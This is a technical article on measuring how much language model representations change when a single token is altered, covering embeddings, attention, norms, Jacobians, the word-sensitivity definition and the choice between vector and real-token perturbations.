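# Sensitivity of language model representations to single-token perturbations

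## Background: from tokens to representations

The sentences "I love her much" and "I love her smile" differ in one word, which changes the object of the verb from a woman to her smile. A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Because it computes with numbers, it first turns each sentence into a list of vectors, and everything it does afterwards depends only on those vectors. If the vectors for the two sentences were nearly identical, the model would have almost no basis for distinguishing them. A token is a small unit of text, and the sensitivity of a representation to a single token is the distance the vectors move when that token changes.

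In *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers*, Bombari and Mondelli (2024) ran the pair of sentences through BERT-Base, a language model from 2018, and found that the weights it computes between words formed a different pattern for each sentence. They also gave the chat model Llama2-7b-chat two prompts that differed in one word. The first prompt asked for a "Yes" if a film review was positive. The review was clearly hostile, and the model's output was "No". When "positive" was changed to "negative", the output correctly changed to "Yes".

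A good representation should change very little when a typo leaves the meaning intact, as in "I love her smlie" for "I love her smile". Trained models only partly achieve this. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) took questions that each model could answer correctly and added typos to between one and sixteen tokens. Accuracy fell in every model, though less in the larger ones.

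Sensitivity is sometimes desirable and sometimes not, and the size of a change in representation does not show which case applies. Whether an edit preserves meaning depends on the edit, not the model, as *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so a tester has to determine this first. The benchmark in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) includes both edits that should leave the answer unchanged and edits that change the correct answer. For image classifiers, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) likewise distinguishes errors of excessive sensitivity from errors of excessive invariance, in which the classifier's output stays the same although the image's true class has changed.

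In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) made the comparison directly on the vectors. They inserted one word into a sentence, either a stray article ("a", "the") or "not", and measured how similar the new sentence vector was to the old one. The article should move the vector only a little, and the negation should move it more. For GroNLP, a Dutch model, on short descriptions of job skills, the two distributions of similarity barely overlapped (0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1). But for FastText, an older method, the article moved the vector further than the negation did. Inserting a word, unlike replacing one, also shifts every later word by one position, so this test mixes a change of content with a change of position.

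### Tokens, embeddings and the matrix X

Before a model processes text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are units from a fixed, finite vocabulary. Phuong and Hutter (2022) compare three kinds of unit in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*. Single letters make very long sequences, while whole words need a very large vocabulary and can't represent new words. The usual choice is sub-words. A common word such as "is" often has its own token, other words are split into segments such as "ing" or "pre", and single characters stay in the vocabulary so that any word can be spelled out. GPT-2, from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. According to *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026), Llama 2 had 32,000 in 2023, and Qwen3.5 4B, a small model from 2026, has 248,320.

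Tokens and words do not match one to one. Rabe and Clymo (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, show that GPT-4 splits "strawberry" differently depending on capitals, a leading space and the surrounding characters. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that one wrong character often breaks a token into several unrelated pieces. A stray space inside a word has the same effect, according to *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making such edits. Counted in tokens, a one-letter typo can therefore be a bigger change than replacing "much" with "smile", and it can also increase the number of tokens. A single-token perturbation changes one unit of the model's input, which may or may not be one word.

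Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector of d numbers, and the embedding table holds one such vector per token. Training sets the numbers. The model looks up the vector for each token in the text; in GPT-2 and many other models it then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, since otherwise "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would be the same collection of vectors. Stacking the results gives the matrix

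$$X = [x_1, \dots, x_n]^\top \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times d},$$

with one row for each of the n tokens. (Phuong and Hutter write the transpose, with one column per token.) The number n is the context length. The smallest GPT-2 has d = 768, and Qwen3.5 4B has d = 2,560.

If each word of "I love her smile" is one token and the model adds no special markers at the start or end of the text, then with d = 768, X is a 4 × 768 matrix of 3,072 numbers. The matrix for "I love her much" has the same first three rows but a different fourth row. The position vector in that row is the same for both sentences, so the two rows differ by the embedding of "smile" minus the embedding of "much".

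### Fully connected and attention layers

A network transforms X in steps called layers. The representation map φ takes X to the vectors that one layer or a whole network computes. Much of the theory of single-token sensitivity compares two kinds of layer that combine the rows of X in very different ways.

A fully connected layer begins by flattening X: it lays the n rows end to end to make one long vector, flat(X), with nd entries. It multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights V and applies a non-linearity ρ to each entry of the result:

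$$\varphi(X) = \rho\big(V\,\mathrm{flat}(X)\big).$$

A common choice for ρ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of the output, called a neuron, is ρ applied to a weighted sum of all nd numbers. One token contributes d of those numbers, which is a quarter of them in a four-token sentence and 1/512 in a 512-token text. The weights are tied to positions and do not change with the text.

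Real language models are mostly transformers, which apply their fully connected layers to each row separately, never to the flattened text. Theorists use the flattened version as a point of comparison. In a transformer, information passes from one token to another through attention.

An attention layer first computes a score for every pair of tokens. It multiplies each row of X by one weight matrix, W_Q, to get a "query" and by another, W_K, to get a "key". The score S_ij is the inner product of token i's query with token j's key, divided by the square root of d′, the length of those vectors:

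$$S = \frac{X W_Q^\top W_K X^\top}{\sqrt{d'}} \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times n}.$$

The softmax function then turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} e^{S_{il}}}.$$

Finally, the layer multiplies each row of X by a third matrix, W_V, to get a "value". Its output for token i is the average of all the values, weighted by row i of P. In matrix form, the output is P X W_V^⊤. Transformers run several of these computations, called heads, in parallel and combine the results; BERT-Base has twelve heads per layer.

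The exponential in the softmax affects sensitivity because it allows a moderate change in one score to shift nearly all the weight in the average to one token. If four tokens have equal scores, each gets a weight of 0.25. Raising the last token's score by 2 increases its weight to 0.71. Raising it by 5 instead increases the weight to 0.98, leaving less than 0.01 for each of the other three tokens.

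Replacing "much" with "smile" changes this computation in three places. The new query changes the fourth row of scores, the new key changes the fourth column, and the new value changes one of the vectors in every average. The new key and value can therefore change the outputs for "I", "love" and "her" too, even though those words are the same.

Three further parts of the transformer affect what a changed token can reach:

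- Causal masking sets the weight of every later token to zero, so that the output at position i depends only on tokens 1 to i.
- Layer normalisation shifts and rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate.
- A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so that X becomes X + f(X).

Unlike BERT in its usual form, GPT-2 uses causal masking, so its vectors for "I love her" are exactly the same whichever word comes fourth. Changing the first token, however, can change the vectors at all four positions. GPT-2 and the Pythia models normalise before each layer, while OLMo 3 normalises after each layer (*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, 2026).

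### Norms, the Jacobian and the Lipschitz constant

To say how far a representation moves, one needs a measure of length. The Euclidean norm of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the Frobenius norm does the same for a matrix:

$$\|v\|_2 = \Big(\sum_i v_i^2\Big)^{1/2}, \qquad \|X\|_F = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x_i\|_2^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Adding a vector Δ to one row of X changes X by exactly ‖Δ‖₂ in the Frobenius norm, however long the text is. Bombari and Mondelli write ‖A‖₂ for the Frobenius norm of a matrix, but most papers on Lipschitz constants use the same symbol for the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The 100 × 100 identity matrix, for example, has a Frobenius norm of 10 and a spectral norm of 1.

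The Jacobian describes how a function responds to very small changes of input. It is the matrix of all the partial derivatives, one row for each output and one column for each input:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j}, \qquad f(x + \varepsilon) \approx f(x) + J\varepsilon \ \text{ for small } \varepsilon.$$

An attention layer that maps the 4 × 768 matrix above to another of the same shape has 3,072 inputs and 3,072 outputs, so its Jacobian has about 9.4 million entries. The 768 columns for the fourth token describe, to first order, how changes to that token's vector affect the whole output. But replacing "much" with "smile" is a finite change, and because the softmax is nonlinear, the Jacobian may predict its effect poorly.

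The Lipschitz constant covers changes of any size. Over a set 𝒳 of inputs it is the largest ratio of output change to input change:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f;\mathcal{X}) = \sup_{X \neq Y \in \mathcal{X}} \frac{\|f(X) - f(Y)\|_F}{\|X - Y\|_F}.$$

The local Lipschitz constant at a single input is the spectral norm of the Jacobian at that input. For simple components, the Lipschitz constant is known exactly. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives 1 for the ReLU, the spectral norm of the weight matrix for a linear layer, and 1/2 for the softmax, which earlier papers had often assumed to be 1. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) also proves the softmax value and reports that all estimates on attention scores from GPT-2 and Qwen3 were below 1/2.

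Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when the embeddings can have arbitrarily large norms. The attention scores are products of one row of X with another, so a given shift in one row changes the scores more when the rows have larger norms. In practice, as Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) observe in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, normalisation keeps the rows entering an attention layer within a fixed radius, and the constant is finite on such a bounded set.

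A Lipschitz constant compares absolute distances and allows every row of X to change at once. Word sensitivity is narrower. It measures the largest relative change in φ(X) that a bounded shift of one row can cause, so a large Lipschitz constant does not guarantee high word sensitivity.

### Untrained and trained networks

All of these quantities depend on the weights, and the research divides by where the weights come from. An untrained network has random weights. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) describes this initialization for the smallest GPT-2, which has twelve blocks of layers and about 124 million weights. Each weight starts as a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.02. For the matrices whose output joins a residual connection, the standard deviation is about a fifth of that, to keep the size of the vectors stable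 from block to block. Training then adjusts all the weights to predict text.

Theorists favour models with random weights because they isolate the effect of the architecture. Bombari and Mondelli study a fully connected layer with random weights, called the random features map, and an attention layer with random weights, called the random attention features map. Their results apply before training has changed the weights, whereas measurements on a trained model reflect both the architecture and the training data. Castin and colleagues measured both pretrained models and a randomly initialised GPT-2.

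In a wholly untrained model, the embeddings are random as well as the layers. The vectors for "much" and "smile" are then no more or less related than those for any other two tokens, so the network cannot treat a change of meaning differently from a harmless swap. Many experiments on "untrained" layers do not use a wholly untrained model. Bombari and Mondelli, for example, fed their random layers BERT-Base's trained embeddings of film reviews, so the relations between word vectors were learned.

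## Defining the change: what is divided by what

When one token changes, the representation moves by some distance. That distance is hard to interpret without knowing how long the representation was to begin with, so Bombari and Mondelli divide the one by the other. Let Xⁱ(Δ) be the matrix that results from adding a vector Δ to row i of X and leaving every other row alone. The word sensitivity of a representation map φ at the text X is

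$$\mathcal{S}_\varphi(X) = \sup_{i \in \{1,\dots,n\},\ \|\Delta\|_2 \le \sqrt d} \frac{\|\varphi(X^i(\Delta)) - \varphi(X)\|_F}{\|\varphi(X)\|_F}.$$

### The parts of the formula

The ratio divides the distance between the representations of the changed and original texts by the length of the original representation. The supremum, written sup, is the largest value that the ratio reaches or approaches over all n positions and all vectors Δ of length at most √d, including those for which x_i + Δ is not the embedding of any real token. A value of 0.1 means that no permitted change to one token moves the representation by more than a tenth of its original length. The result is specific to one text and one set of weights.

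The budget is √d because Bombari and Mondelli assume that every embedding has length √d, which a user can arrange by rescaling the rows of X beforehand. With d = 768, that length is about 27.7.

The budget is therefore as large as the token itself. Choosing Δ = −x_i wipes out the row and leaves only zeros. Other choices of Δ rotate the embedding by up to 60 degrees without changing its length. (An embedding of the same length at a right angle to x_i is √(2d) away, which is beyond the budget.) The change is small only in comparison with the whole input. Since n rows of length √d give X a Frobenius norm of √(nd),

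$$\frac{\|\Delta\|_2}{\|X\|_F} \le \frac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt{nd}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

Bombari and Mondelli call the word sensitivity of a map low, or o(1), if it tends to 0 as the context length n grows, whatever the text. They call it high, or Ω(1), if it stays above some positive constant as n grows. Both terms describe how sensitivity changes with n, so a measurement at a single context length cannot establish either. For example, a sensitivity of 0.2 at n = 100 is consistent with 2/√n, which tends to 0, and with a constant 0.2.

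### Two maps worked by hand

The simplest map is the identity, φ(X) = X. Its numerator is ‖Δ‖₂ and its denominator is √(nd), so the ratio is at most 1/√n, which is 0.1 for a text of 100 tokens and 0.05 for 400 tokens. By the definition above, the identity has low word sensitivity, even though its output contains every embedding intact and the changed word can be identified from it. Low word sensitivity means that one token accounts for a small part of the representation's total length, though the representation may still contain all the information about that token.

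Multiplying the identity's output by 10 multiplies its Lipschitz constant by 10, but it leaves the word sensitivity unchanged because the factor cancels.

Now take the map that averages the rows of X into a single vector. An attention layer with equal weights and no value matrix does the same and writes the average into all n rows, which does not alter the ratio. Adding Δ to one row moves the average by Δ/n, so the numerator is at most √d/n whatever the other tokens are. The denominator depends heavily on them:

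$$\mathcal{S}(X) = \frac{\sqrt d / n}{\big\|\tfrac1n \sum_j x_j\big\|_2} = \frac{\sqrt d}{\big\|\sum_j x_j\big\|_2}.$$

If the tokens are orthogonal (at right angles to one another, which requires n ≤ d), their sum has length √(nd) and the ratio is 1/√n. If the tokens are identical, their sum has length n√d and the ratio is 1/n. At n = 100, the same shift of the average therefore gives a ratio of 0.1 for orthogonal tokens and 0.01 for identical ones.

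Texts between these extremes behave more like the identical case than one might expect. Suppose every pair of embeddings has a cosine similarity of 0.1, where 0 means orthogonal and 1 means pointing the same way. The squared length of the sum is then nd + 0.1·n(n − 1)d, and the second term dominates for long texts.

| Map and text | Word sensitivity | n = 100 | n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, any text | 1/√n | 0.1 | 0.05 |
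| Averaging, orthogonal tokens | 1/√n | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Averaging, all cosines 0.1 | 1/√(n + 0.1n(n − 1)) | 0.030 | 0.008 |
| Averaging, identical tokens | 1/n | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

A small component common to all the embeddings is enough to make the ratio fall like 1/n, because it increases the denominator but carries no information about which token changed.

The ratio can also exceed 1. If the embeddings partly cancel, so that their sum is half as long as a single token's embedding, the averaging map has a word sensitivity of 2. If they cancel completely, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Relative measures of rounding error can also become infinite, and *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (2025) calls this largely an artefact of measuring in relative terms. A very high ratio may therefore reflect a short original vector more than a large movement, so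 it helps to report the numerator and denominator separately.

If the representation's length stays the same, the ratio depends only on the angle between the old and new representations. It is √2, or about 1.41, if they are at right angles, and 2 if they point in opposite directions. A ratio above 2 is possible only if the new representation is longer than the old one.

### Relative or absolute change

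Dividing an error by the size of the quantity it affects is standard in numerical analysis because, as *Numerical Matrix Decomposition* (2021) explains, the size of an error alone gives little useful information. The field's usual measure of sensitivity, the condition number, is the relative change in the output divided by the relative change in the input, for the worst small perturbation. Word sensitivity omits the division by the relative change in the input. This can be restored by dividing word sensitivity by 1/√n, the largest relative change in the input that the budget allows. The identity map then scores 1 at every context length, as expected, because it neither amplifies nor dampens changes. A map with high word sensitivity amplifies relative changes by a factor that grows at least as fast as √n.

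Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, prefer absolute change. They study chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out reasoning steps before its answer. They represent the question by a vector x and the state of the reasoning after k steps by a hidden vector h_k = f(h_{k−1}, x). The function f has Lipschitz constant γ with respect to the hidden vector and C with respect to the question. If a perturbation δ shifts the question, the resulting shift ε_K in the hidden vector after K steps satisfies

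$$\|\varepsilon_K\| \le \Big(A\gamma^K + \frac{C}{1-\gamma}\,(1-\gamma^K)\Big)\|\delta\|,$$

where A is the largest value of ‖ε₁‖/‖δ‖. For γ below 1 the bound tends to C‖δ‖/(1 − γ), so it never reaches zero, however long the reasoning. Wang and colleagues also conclude that more steps make the bound smaller. That would require A to be larger than C/(1 − γ). But the original and the perturbed reasoning start from the same hidden vector, so A is at most C, and the bound actually rises with K.

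Every length in this bound is absolute. Wang and colleagues defend this choice in an appendix, arguing that a model's answer depends on the actual output vector, so a substantial shift in the logits (the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities) can change the answer even when the relative change is small. They object to dividing by the size of the input, but their argument applies equally to dividing by the size of the output.

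Suppose the logits for four answer options are 20.0, 19.9, 19.8 and 19.7. Raising the second by 0.2 changes the answer, although the relative change is only 0.005. Subtracting 19.85 from all four logits leaves every probability unchanged, but the same increase of 0.2 is then a relative change of 0.89. The relative change in logits therefore depends on an arbitrary offset. Whether the answer changes depends on the absolute shift compared with the gap between the top two options.

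Their experiments do not settle which way of measuring vectors is better, because the main measure of instability is how much a model's answers vary across differently worded prompts, and the results are compatible with either. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, this variation ranged from 0.097 for Qwen3-8b to 0.475 for Llama2-7b on a normalised entropy scale.

Inside the network, the case for relative change is stronger, because vectors at different depths have very different lengths. Residual connections give each position a running vector, called the residual stream. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that the length of this vector grew by a factor of 4.3 over the layers it analysed in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. A disturbance that stayed at 5% of the vector's length would therefore grow 4.3-fold in absolute terms over those layers in GPT-2 small, but only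 1.5-fold in Gemma. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that growth from the input embeddings to the final layers often reaches several orders of magnitude. Comparing absolute distances across layers or models therefore confuses the size of the disturbance with the scale of the vectors. *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) raises the opposite case of a network that shrinks every input. Absolute changes in such a network would also be small, but the network would be no more stable.

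In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) replaced a token with its nearest neighbour in a BERT model trained to classify film reviews, and measured the absolute distance ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖. The average distance increased from layer to layer, except at the last. Because they did not divide by vector length, the increase could come from greater relative disturbance, longer vectors, or both.

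The way a transformer uses its hidden vectors is another reason to divide. In models that normalise before each layer, the layer receives a rescaled vector, so its computation depends far more on the vector's direction than on its length (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*). The logits are also computed from a normalised version of the final hidden vector, as the equations in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) show. The same paper measures each layer's contribution relative to the length of the residual stream. Wang and colleagues' argument is therefore convincing for logits, but it does not apply to the hidden vectors of such models.

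### When one row dominates the denominator

Normalisation inside a transformer works on one token at a time, whereas word sensitivity divides by the length of the whole matrix. This can make a large difference in trained models. McClendon and colleagues describe "massive activations", a few coordinates that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. These are concentrated at one token position and are nearly the same for every input. In Llama-2-7B, the length of the first token's vector rises sharply around layer 2, according to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026).

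Suppose a representation has 100 rows, of which 99 have length 1 and one has length 100. The whole matrix has length 100.5. If a perturbation moved each of the 99 short rows by a distance of 1 and left the long row unchanged, the length of the change divided by the length of the matrix would be 0.099. Without the long row, the ratio would be 1. A researcher who reported only the first ratio would conclude that the representation had hardly moved.

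One remedy is to compute a separate ratio for each row and then average them. Another is to divide the change in each coordinate by that coordinate's own size. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) distinguishes "normwise" distances, which use the length of the whole vector, from "componentwise" ones, which treat each coordinate separately. But a coordinate near zero produces a huge componentwise ratio.

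Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, dealt with outliers by deleting the five coordinates with the highest variance before comparing clean and perturbed text. Their measure of similarity, centred kernel alignment (CKA), starts from the matrices a and ã of hidden vectors for the two texts. After subtracting the average row from each to get a_c and ã_c, it is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(a,\tilde a) = \frac{\|a_c^\top \tilde a_c\|_F^2}{\|a_c^\top a_c\|_F\,\|\tilde a_c^\top \tilde a_c\|_F}.$$

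Subtracting the average removes the kind of common component that lowered the ratio for the averaging map. But CKA would still equal 1 if every row of the matrix doubled in length or if all the rows rotated together, even though the Euclidean distance could be large.

### Euclidean distance or cosine similarity

Many researchers compare vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which disregards length. When a vector h rotates by an angle θ and keeps its length, the Euclidean distance it travels is

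$$\|h - h'\|_2 = \|h\|_2\sqrt{2(1-\cos\theta)},$$

as Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, set out. The relative change is the square root alone. A cosine of 0.99, which sounds like almost no change, corresponds to a relative change of 0.14. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to 0.45, and a cosine of 0.5 to 1. If a vector only becomes longer or shorter, the cosine remains 1 however far it moves.

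To test whether this limitation matters, Vardhan and Teja rotated or rescaled the hidden vectors of all tokens in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model, moving them the same Euclidean distance in both cases. At a distance of 1, with vectors typically 15 to 25 long, rotation raised the model's prediction loss by 0.368 and rescaling raised it by 0.009. These results suggest that cosine measures the kind of change that matters, while Euclidean distance gives the same value to two changes with very different effects.

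Their grammar test gave the opposite result. When undisturbed, the model preferred sentences such as "The dogs run" to "The dogs runs" 89.5% of the time. At a distance of 5, rotation lowered accuracy to 87.9%, while rescaling lowered it to 69.1%. A cosine measure would have recorded no initial change in the rescaled vectors. Rescaling has an effect even though the model normalises before each layer, because the layer adds its output to the vector as it was before normalisation. Rescaling that vector therefore changes the balance between old and new content. The pattern held in Pythia-1.4B but differed in models with another form of normalisation.

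Euclidean distance is the safer choice for a general definition because it measures changes in both length and direction, though neither it nor cosine distance is right for every purpose. Reporting the cosine as well shows how much of the change is in direction.

The choice of length measure seems to matter less. Conti and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with the sum of absolute differences and with the largest single difference in place of the Euclidean norm. They looked for the tokens whose replacement moved the embeddings least, which were mostly punctuation and numbers. The counts of each token's appearances in that group correlated at 0.99 between every pair of norms. Agreement on the ranking of the twenty most frequent tokens was somewhat lower, between 0.92 and 0.96.

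### Which rows to measure, and which token to change

The formula counts the change in every row of the output. In a model that generates text, however, only the final layer's vector at the last position directly determines the next token. *TensorLens* (2026) measures only the change in that vector, as the mean squared difference between its values for the original and perturbed inputs. For RoBERTa, which reads text in both directions, it uses the final vector of a special marker, which commonly represents the whole text.

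Measuring the change in the last row alone can give a very different ratio from measuring it over all n rows. For the identity map, changing the last token can alter the last row by its full length, which gives a ratio of 1, while changing any other token leaves the last row unchanged, which gives 0. Over all rows, both changes give 1/√n.

Causal masking adds a bias towards early tokens, since a change at position i can move at most n − i + 1 rows. In a 100-token text whose output rows all have the same length, if the last token changes and its row moves by its full length, the ratio over the whole matrix is only 0.1, even though the vector used to predict the next token may have changed completely. The last row is the better choice for questions about the next prediction. Measuring all rows makes sense when later computation uses all of them, as in a classifier that takes the whole matrix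 as input.

One can also measure the change separately for each pair of positions. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, use the norm of the Jacobian of token j's final vector with respect to token i's input vector. To estimate the pattern in Gemma 7B, they changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare, keeping the number of tokens the same, and recorded how far each position moved in each layer. The disturbance spread much further when they removed the start-of-text marker. A single ratio for the whole matrix would show the difference in total movement but not where it occurred.

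There is a similar choice about the token to change. Word sensitivity takes the position with the greatest effect. Consider a map that outputs the first embedding and discards the rest. Its word sensitivity is 1 at every context length, so it counts as high, although a change to any other token has no effect. The average over positions is 1/n, and the figure for position 2 is 0. The largest value answers whether some token can matter, the average describes a typical token, and a fixed position suits a question about a particular word. (Average sensitivity, a measure with a longer history, adds up the effects over positions.)

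In a fully connected layer with random weights, the position of the perturbed token makes no difference in principle, because the weights at every position come from the same distribution. Bombari and Mondelli therefore perturbed only the first token when they estimated that layer's sensitivity. Their theorem on random attention covers every position, so the high sensitivity of random attention does not depend on one unusual token. In a trained model the positions are not interchangeable, so testing one position gives only a lower bound on the maximum sensitivity.

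### From the ratio to the Jacobian

For very small Δ, the ratio reduces to a statement about derivatives. Let J_i be the d columns of the Jacobian that belong to token i. Then

$$\varphi(X^i(\Delta)) \approx \varphi(X) + J_i\Delta, \qquad \frac{\|\varphi(X^i(\Delta)) - \varphi(X)\|}{\|\varphi(X)\|} \approx \frac{\|J_i\Delta\|}{\|\varphi(X)\|}.$$

(Here the output is written as one long vector.) Extending the approximation to the full budget and taking the worst direction for Δ brings in the spectral norm of J_i:

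$$\mathcal{S}_\varphi(X) \approx \max_i \frac{\sqrt d\,\|J_i\|_{\mathrm{spectral}}}{\|\varphi(X)\|}.$$

The formula is exact for a linear map. The identity has ‖J_i‖ = 1, which gives √d/√(nd) = 1/√n, and the averaging map has ‖J_i‖ = 1/n, which gives the results in the table. The formula is also a condition number that measures the input change relative to the length of the changed token, which √d represents.

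The approximation can fail badly for attention because the softmax is far from linear over the range of scores that a change of length √d can produce. In Bombari and Mondelli's random attention layer, the scores typically have size 1, but a perturbation that uses the full budget and points in the most effective direction can raise another token's score for the changed token by about √d, or 28 when d = 768.

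Suppose a token has the same score as the other 99 tokens in a text, so its attention weight is 0.01. The derivative of the weight with respect to the score is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. If the score rises by 5, the derivative predicts a weight of about 0.06, but the true weight is 0.60. In the earlier example of four tokens, the derivative overestimates the change, predicting an impossible weight of 1.19 instead of 0.98. A token that already holds nearly all the attention has a derivative close to zero, but a large enough fall in its score would still remove nearly all of its attention. Wang and colleagues describe this behaviour as "winner-takes-all" switching between competing tokens.

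The scores are not linear in Δ either. The changed token's score for itself depends on Δ through both its query and its key, which produces a squared term that the Jacobian leaves out. At the full budget, that term can be as large as the linear one.

The Jacobian formula can thus overestimate or underestimate the true word sensitivity. It remains accurate for perturbations small enough to leave the attention weights nearly unchanged. Whether a word replacement is that small depends on the two words and the model, so swapping "greatest" for "best" in Gemma 7B gives a finite change that only approximates the derivative.

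## Choosing the perturbation: any vector or a real token

The definition of word sensitivity lets Δ be any vector within the budget, but someone editing a text can only replace one token with another. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so each position allows 50,256 replacements, and the rest of the 768-dimensional embedding space corresponds to no token. The worst case over vectors can therefore be much larger than the worst case over real tokens.

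### Why researchers perturb embeddings

A derivative is defined using arbitrarily small changes, but replacing one token with another is always a discrete change. Each token can be written as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, and no other token's vector is only slightly different from the one for "much". But a model can process any embedding, including one a tenth of the way from "much" to "smile", so the Jacobian exists and describes how the model's representations begin to change along that path.

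Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, moved the perturbation to the embeddings for this reason. They wanted to use adversarial training, a method from image recognition that trains a classifier on inputs altered to increase its error. They joined the embeddings of a film review into one long vector s, computed the gradient g of the log-probability of the correct label, and added

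$$r = -\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s),$$

which is, to first order, the most harmful perturbation of length ε. The error rate on test reviews fell from 7.39% to 6.21%, and to 5.91% with a variant that also used unlabelled reviews. Random noise in place of r only lowered it to 7.20%. In a space with so many dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to the gradient and so has little effect on the loss.

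Miyato and colleagues proposed this method only to help the classifier generalise, not to protect it against an attacker, because the perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker would presumably have no access to the embeddings. They also standardised the embeddings so that the model could not make the perturbation insignificant by learning very long ones. Bombari and Mondelli's requirement that every embedding has length √d has a similar effect, since it ties the perturbation budget to the length of a token's embedding.

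The maximum is also easier to search for over vectors. Testing every single-token replacement in a 100-token text takes about 5 million runs of GPT-2, or 25 million runs of Qwen3.5 4B, which has a larger vocabulary. A researcher working with vectors can use gradient ascent instead, although it may miss the true maximum.

Allowing any vector makes proofs more general, because a theorem about all vectors within a budget holds for any vocabulary. Proving a theorem about only real tokens would require assumptions about where training places their embeddings.

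Bombari and Mondelli give a shorter justification. They acknowledge that tokens come from a discrete vocabulary, but note that theoretical work commonly uses the embedding space and that practical language model algorithms also carry out critical steps there. Neither point shows that the worst vector resembles a real word. They leave tokenisation and the discreteness of text to future work.

### What a bound covers and what it leaves open

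Let e_v be the embedding of token v in the vocabulary 𝒱, rescaled to length √d. The largest relative change that a real replacement within the budget can cause is

$$\mathcal{D}_\varphi(X) = \max_{\substack{i,\; v \in \mathcal{V} \\ \|e_v - x_i\|_2 \le \sqrt d}} \frac{\|\varphi(X^i(e_v - x_i)) - \varphi(X)\|_F}{\|\varphi(X)\|_F} \;\le\; \mathcal{S}_\varphi(X).$$

The inequality holds because every such replacement is also a permitted vector. An upper bound on word sensitivity therefore also applies to real words within the budget. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the word sensitivity of the random features map is at most a constant divided by √n.

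A large value of 𝒮 gives no such information about 𝒟. Suppose that the last coordinate of every embedding in the vocabulary is zero, and consider a map that outputs X together with one extra number, ten times the sum of the last coordinates:

$$\varphi(X) = \Big(X,\; 10\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_{jd}\Big).$$

For real text the extra number is always zero, so the map behaves like the identity. At n = 100, no real replacement within the budget changes the output by more than 0.1 of its length. But a perturbation of length √d along the last coordinate changes the extra number by 10√d. The relative change in the output is then 1.005, so the map has a word sensitivity above 1.

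In the main positive result about attention, Bombari and Mondelli prove that, for the random attention features map, some vector within the budget changes the output by a constant fraction, however long the text. The proof doesn't give a formula for the vector or show that it is near a real token. When they tested a pretrained BERT-Base, they again used a vector instead of a real token, computing it from the first layer's attention weights.

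A rough calculation suggests how much harder it is to find a real token with the same effect. If the embeddings are fixed independently of the random weights, the attention score between one token of the text and a candidate replacement elsewhere in it is a normal random variable with variance 1. The chance that at least one of 50,257 candidates scores above 5 is then less than 1.5%, whereas the most effective vector can raise the same score by about 28.

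In a 100-token text, a score of 5 would attract roughly half of that one token's attention. But high word sensitivity comes from a large share of the tokens shifting their attention at once. The theorem does not show whether any real replacement causes this, which depends on the text and the vocabulary.

### Which swaps fit the budget

Two embeddings of length √d with cosine similarity c are a Euclidean distance of √(2d(1 − c)) apart. Swapping one for the other fits the budget only if c is at least 0.5, which is equivalent to the 60-degree limit on rotation.

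| Cosine between the two tokens | Distance at d = 768 | Distance divided by the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.639 | 23.5 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 27.7 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 35.1 | 1.26 |
| 0 (orthogonal) | 39.2 | 1.41 |
| −1 (opposite) | 55.4 | 2 |

The cosine of 0.639 is between "good" and "bad" in the film-review classifier that Miyato and colleagues trained without adversarial perturbations. It corresponds to a cosine distance of 0.361, which is one minus the cosine. "Bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", after "great" and "decent". Miyato and colleagues attribute this to grammar, since both adjectives can modify the same nouns and a language model is therefore likely to give them similar embeddings. Adversarial training lowered their cosine to 0.537, which is still within the budget.

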